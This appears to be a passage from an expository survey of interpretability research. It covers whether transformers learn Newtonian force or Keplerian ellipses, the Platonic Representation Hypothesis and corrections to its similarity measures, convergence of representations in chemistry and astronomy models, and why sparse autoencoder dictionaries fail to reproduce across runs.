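In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for reasons the transformer had not learned gravity. One was how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and given every bin an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it had done so only roughly.

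Liu and colleagues used a simpler version of the problem, with one planet and one sun. They entered the positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the networks would tolerate small errors. They varied how many past positions a network could use. To find out what each network had learned, they used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, with weights chosen to predict some quantity as well as possible. The table gives the R² of the best probes.

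| Past positions the network could use | Force on the planet | Shape and direction of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network represented the force almost perfectly, as in Newton's account. With a hundred, it represented the ellipse that the planet follows, as in Kepler's older account. The data were the same, so a single design choice determined which variables were easy to read from the network.

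Force and ellipse are crossing descriptions, meaning that neither can be calculated from the other alone. Suppose one planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, and another follows an ellipse that takes it from a distance of 1 to a distance of 3. When the second planet is closest to the sun, the force per unit of mass is the same for both planets, even though their orbits differ. As the second planet moves to its farthest point, the force on it falls to a ninth of that value while its ellipse stays the same. The two networks as a whole have more in common than this suggests, because each also needs the planet's present position to predict the next one, and the force can be calculated from that position.

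Both descriptions are valid. The network with the longer memory made better long-range predictions, since fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Liu and colleagues expect the force to be more useful in unfamiliar situations, though they haven't tested this. As Vafa and colleagues point out, a probe can also find information in a network that the network doesn't use, so we don't know whether either network bases its predictions on the quantities it represents well.

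### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Photographs and text have no textbook list of correct variables, so researchers compare networks with one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of the input, and the hypothesis is about which inputs get similar lists.

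Huh and colleagues compared a vision network with a language network using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Suppose there are 1,024 pairs. For each picture, we find the ten other pictures whose representations in the vision network are closest to its own. For its caption, we find the ten closest captions in the language network. The score is the fraction of the ten pictures whose captions are among those ten captions, averaged over all the pairs. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

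The highest scores were about 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten. That is far above chance but far below 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether it indicates strong or weak agreement. They were more interested in how agreement increased with performance. Language networks that predicted text better agreed more closely with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly.

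They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, come from nearby moments. The best such network makes the similarity between its representations of a and b equal, up to a constant, to

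log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every sensor gives each event its own distinct reading, changing the sensor only renames the events. The probabilities stay the same, and so do the similarities.

This assumption leaves out the hard cases. A black-and-white camera gives some red and green objects the same reading, which changes the probabilities, and a chemist without whifnium gets the same readings from both kinds of argon. Huh and colleagues accept that networks can't converge completely if their inputs contain different information. They suggest that networks can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. Consistent with this, they found that more detailed captions raised the scores.

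### How much agreement comes from the measure?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some popular measures give high scores to networks that have nothing in common. One of them, CKA, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other. If two sets of representations for 1,024 inputs are independent random numbers, the usual form of CKA is about 0.16 when each representation has 192 numbers and about 0.89 when each has 8,192. Larger networks have longer representations, so they can seem to converge even when they don't.

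Large networks also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, and with more pairs to compare, the best score will be higher just by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison many times with the captions shuffled among the pictures. They counted only the agreement above what the shuffled captions produced. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The table shows how closely agreement with the vision networks followed the language networks' ability.

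| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarities between all inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall arrangement of the inputs | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each other | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

This means that much of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement came from how it was measured, but the convergence in nearest neighbours was real. The networks placed the same inputs near each other, though not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

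The neighbourhoods that vision and language networks share are fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that, with a fixed number of neighbours, the score falls as the dataset grows. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of a thousand pictures but the nearest 0.001% of a million, so the test becomes much stricter. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) notes that the score stays stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the dataset. Vision and language networks agree about broad classes nearly as well as two networks of the same kind do, but they agree less about the order within a class. For example, both might place a photograph of a dog near other dogs but differ on which dogs are closest.

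*Back into Plato's Cave* also found that the trend reported in 2024 doesn't continue among recent language networks, where better performance on reasoning tests no longer brings closer agreement with vision networks. More detailed captions increase that agreement only up to a point.

A philosophical objection applies even to a perfect measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't establish what a representation is about. If a network responds to dogs and also to foxes seen at dusk, its representation might be of dogs, with some errors, or of a wider category that includes both. A second network with the same pattern of responses would agree with it perfectly, but we still wouldn't know which category either network represents. The objection is only to inferring a shared concept from shared neighbourhoods, not to the evidence that the neighbourhoods are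 shared.

### Shared data or shared design?

If networks agree because they have similar designs, some of the agreement should be there before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language networks were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It concludes that the shared design of transformers makes networks similar at the start and that training makes them less similar. This is suggestive, but CKA can reach 0.89 for unrelated random numbers, so part of the untrained networks' score may come from the measure.

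Another comparison had the opposite result. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the displacements between representations and finds almost no similarity between untrained networks, so on that measure the agreement between trained networks must come from training. It is harder to tell whether the agreement comes from the world or from shared training data, because the largest networks all learn from overlapping parts of the web. The paper calls this an open question.

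Small networks allow tighter control. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair had the same design but different training histories. In one version of the experiment, both reached an accuracy of about 98.7%. Their representations stayed different, and in the main experiment the difference was no smaller after 50,000 training steps than after 10,000. So two networks with the same design and accuracy can still have different representations because of the order in which they learned. This is evidence against the idea that good performance on a single narrow task forces networks to converge. It is weaker evidence about networks that learn many tasks, which are the ones Huh and colleagues expect to converge.

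### Molecules as text and as positions

Varying the kind of input is more informative. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive a molecule as a line of text, such as "CCO" for ethanol, while others receive the position of each atom in space. Models of both types arranged small molecules in partly similar ways, with more agreement than anyone had found between vision and language networks. General language models trained on internet text showed similar agreement when given molecules as text.

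People's habits of photographing and describing things are a less likely explanation here. But the two kinds of input differ less than they seem to. The small molecules in the test were close to their most stable shapes, so the text, which records how the atoms connect, contained most of the information in the atoms' positions. The test was therefore close to the idealised case in which changing the sensor only renames things. Many of the position-based models had also learned from energies calculated with the same family of quantum-chemistry approximations, so their agreement may partly reflect those approximations.

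Training data and design also affected how similar the models were. On materials like those in the training data, two models with different designs but the same data were more alike than two with the same design but different data. On unfamiliar molecules, this pattern reversed. Nearly all the models did badly on those molecules, and their representations had lost much of the chemical information. Models can therefore agree closely because they all leave out the same information.

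Models that predicted energies more accurately usually had representations closer to those of the most accurate model. One family, MACE-OFF, was an exception because it predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them quite differently from the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that its training reached a solution that doesn't generalise. This is plausible, and another model did outperform it on a broader test, but the example still shows that a model can predict well within a limited domain without sharing the abstractions of most other accurate models.

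### The same galaxies through different telescopes

Astronomers have observed many of the same galaxies with different instruments. The Subaru telescope's Hyper Suprime-Cam records mainly visible light from the ground, and the James Webb Space Telescope records infrared light. DESI takes spectra, which show how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength but contain no image.

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven families of networks on such data. They used linear probes to predict the stellar mass of 45,000 galaxies, their rate of star formation relative to that mass, and their redshift, which is how much the universe's expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. Larger networks gave better predictions from both telescopes' images. Networks with better predictions also agreed more about which galaxies are neighbours, even when images were compared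 with spectra. Agreement about the galaxies' overall arrangement showed no such trend, which is what the Aristotelian hypothesis would predict.

Most of these networks had been trained on ordinary photographs, with hardly any images of galaxies. The experiment therefore varies the sensor during testing, but mostly not during training. It shows that galaxies have similarities that persist when the instrument changes, but not that a network trained only on infrared light would develop the same concepts as one trained on visible light.

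Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues applied a stricter test in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026). They examined 36 networks layer by layer, in 139 comparisons between instruments. In every comparison, at least one layer showed more agreement about neighbours than expected by chance, though larger networks did not agree more than smaller ones. They then fitted a linear probe for redshift to a network's representations of one telescope's images and applied it, unchanged, to the same network's representations of the other telescope's images.

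Within one telescope's images, the probes' average R² was 0.50. Across telescopes, R² was negative in every case, with a median of −1.43, so the median squared error was 2.43 times as large as that from always guessing the average redshift. Agreement about neighbours did not predict which networks did better.

Suppose two maps show the same towns, but the second is rotated by 90 degrees. Every town has the same neighbours on both. A rule such as "the higher on the page, the colder the town" works on the first map and fails on the second, although both contain the information it needs. Similarly, the failure of the probes doesn't show that either set of representations lacks the redshift. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and Duraphe and colleagues deliberately tested what happens without one. Someone who located a concept in one network and expected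 to find it in the same place in another could be badly wrong.

In another check, they removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift from the representations, and most of the networks' agreement about neighbours remained. The agreement vanished when they shuffled the galaxies, so it depends on the galaxies themselves, but it isn't mainly about those three quantities. Some of it may concern other physical properties, such as shape, and some may concern features that astronomers would ignore, such as the direction in which a galaxy points.

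### Reading concepts out of a network

So far the comparisons concern whole representations, and they don't pick out individual concepts. The most common tool for that is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train on the internal numbers of the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its two parts. An encoder converts the first network's internal numbers, a, into the strengths z₁, z₂, … of a large set of units, and a decoder tries to rebuild a from those strengths. A typical training rule is to minimise

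‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where â is the rebuilt version and λ sets how heavily the rule penalises active units. The first term rewards accuracy. The second is a penalty that keeps most units at zero, so that only a few are active at once. Researchers hope that each unit will then correspond to one concept, such as a particular city or a programming error. The complete set of units is called a dictionary.

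*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that methods of this kind assume the underlying representation is sparse, meaning that only a few concepts apply to any one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction accuracy can't be used to tell them apart. Chemists before the discovery of whifnium would be in a similar position with the two kinds of argon if these always came mixed in the same proportions.

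The size of a dictionary can affect which concepts it contains. Suppose a network represents a picture of a coloured shape by adding an arrow for the colour to an arrow for the shape. There are five colours and five shapes, and all ten arrows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A dictionary of ten units can have one for each colour and one for each shape. A red square then activates two units at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2 (leaving out λ). A dictionary of 25 units can have one for every combination, so a red square activates a single unit at strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild every picture perfectly, but the larger one has no separate units for "red" and "square".

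Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found something similar in language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the units of a larger dictionary and found that many of these units were combinations of units from a smaller one, and so were not basic. But the smaller dictionaries missed features that larger ones included. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size gives the one correct list of concepts. They advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task, which is much the same advice Grad gave about choosing an entropy.

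Two dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Suppose the dictionary in the example has room for the ten basic units and three more, which can stand for any three of the 25 combinations. There are 2,300 ways to choose the three, and if all the combinations are equally common, every choice gives the same average penalty. The random numbers from which training starts could then determine which three combinations get their own units.

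Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same network with the same data and changed only the random starting numbers. Dictionaries of about 131,000 units, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They saw the same problem in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. Autoencoders trained with a penalty like the one above were more stable than a newer type that allows only a fixed number of units to be active. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that dictionaries can function well without reproducible features.

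These experiments use the same world, training data and network under study, so the differences can come only from the tool. A dictionary is in effect a second coarse-graining. Training does the first, by leading the network to keep some information about the world and discard the rest. A researcher does the second, by sorting the network's internal states into units. The units depend on the researcher's choice of dictionary size, penalty and starting values, much as the entropy of Jaynes's crystal depends on the experimenter's choice of variables.

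Features that reappear across dictionaries are more likely to be ones the network really represents, though they might also reflect a bias that all the dictionaries share. To compare two networks fairly, researchers would first need to train several dictionaries on each one. If two dictionaries for a single network share only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between dictionaries for different networks is no evidence that the networks use different concepts.
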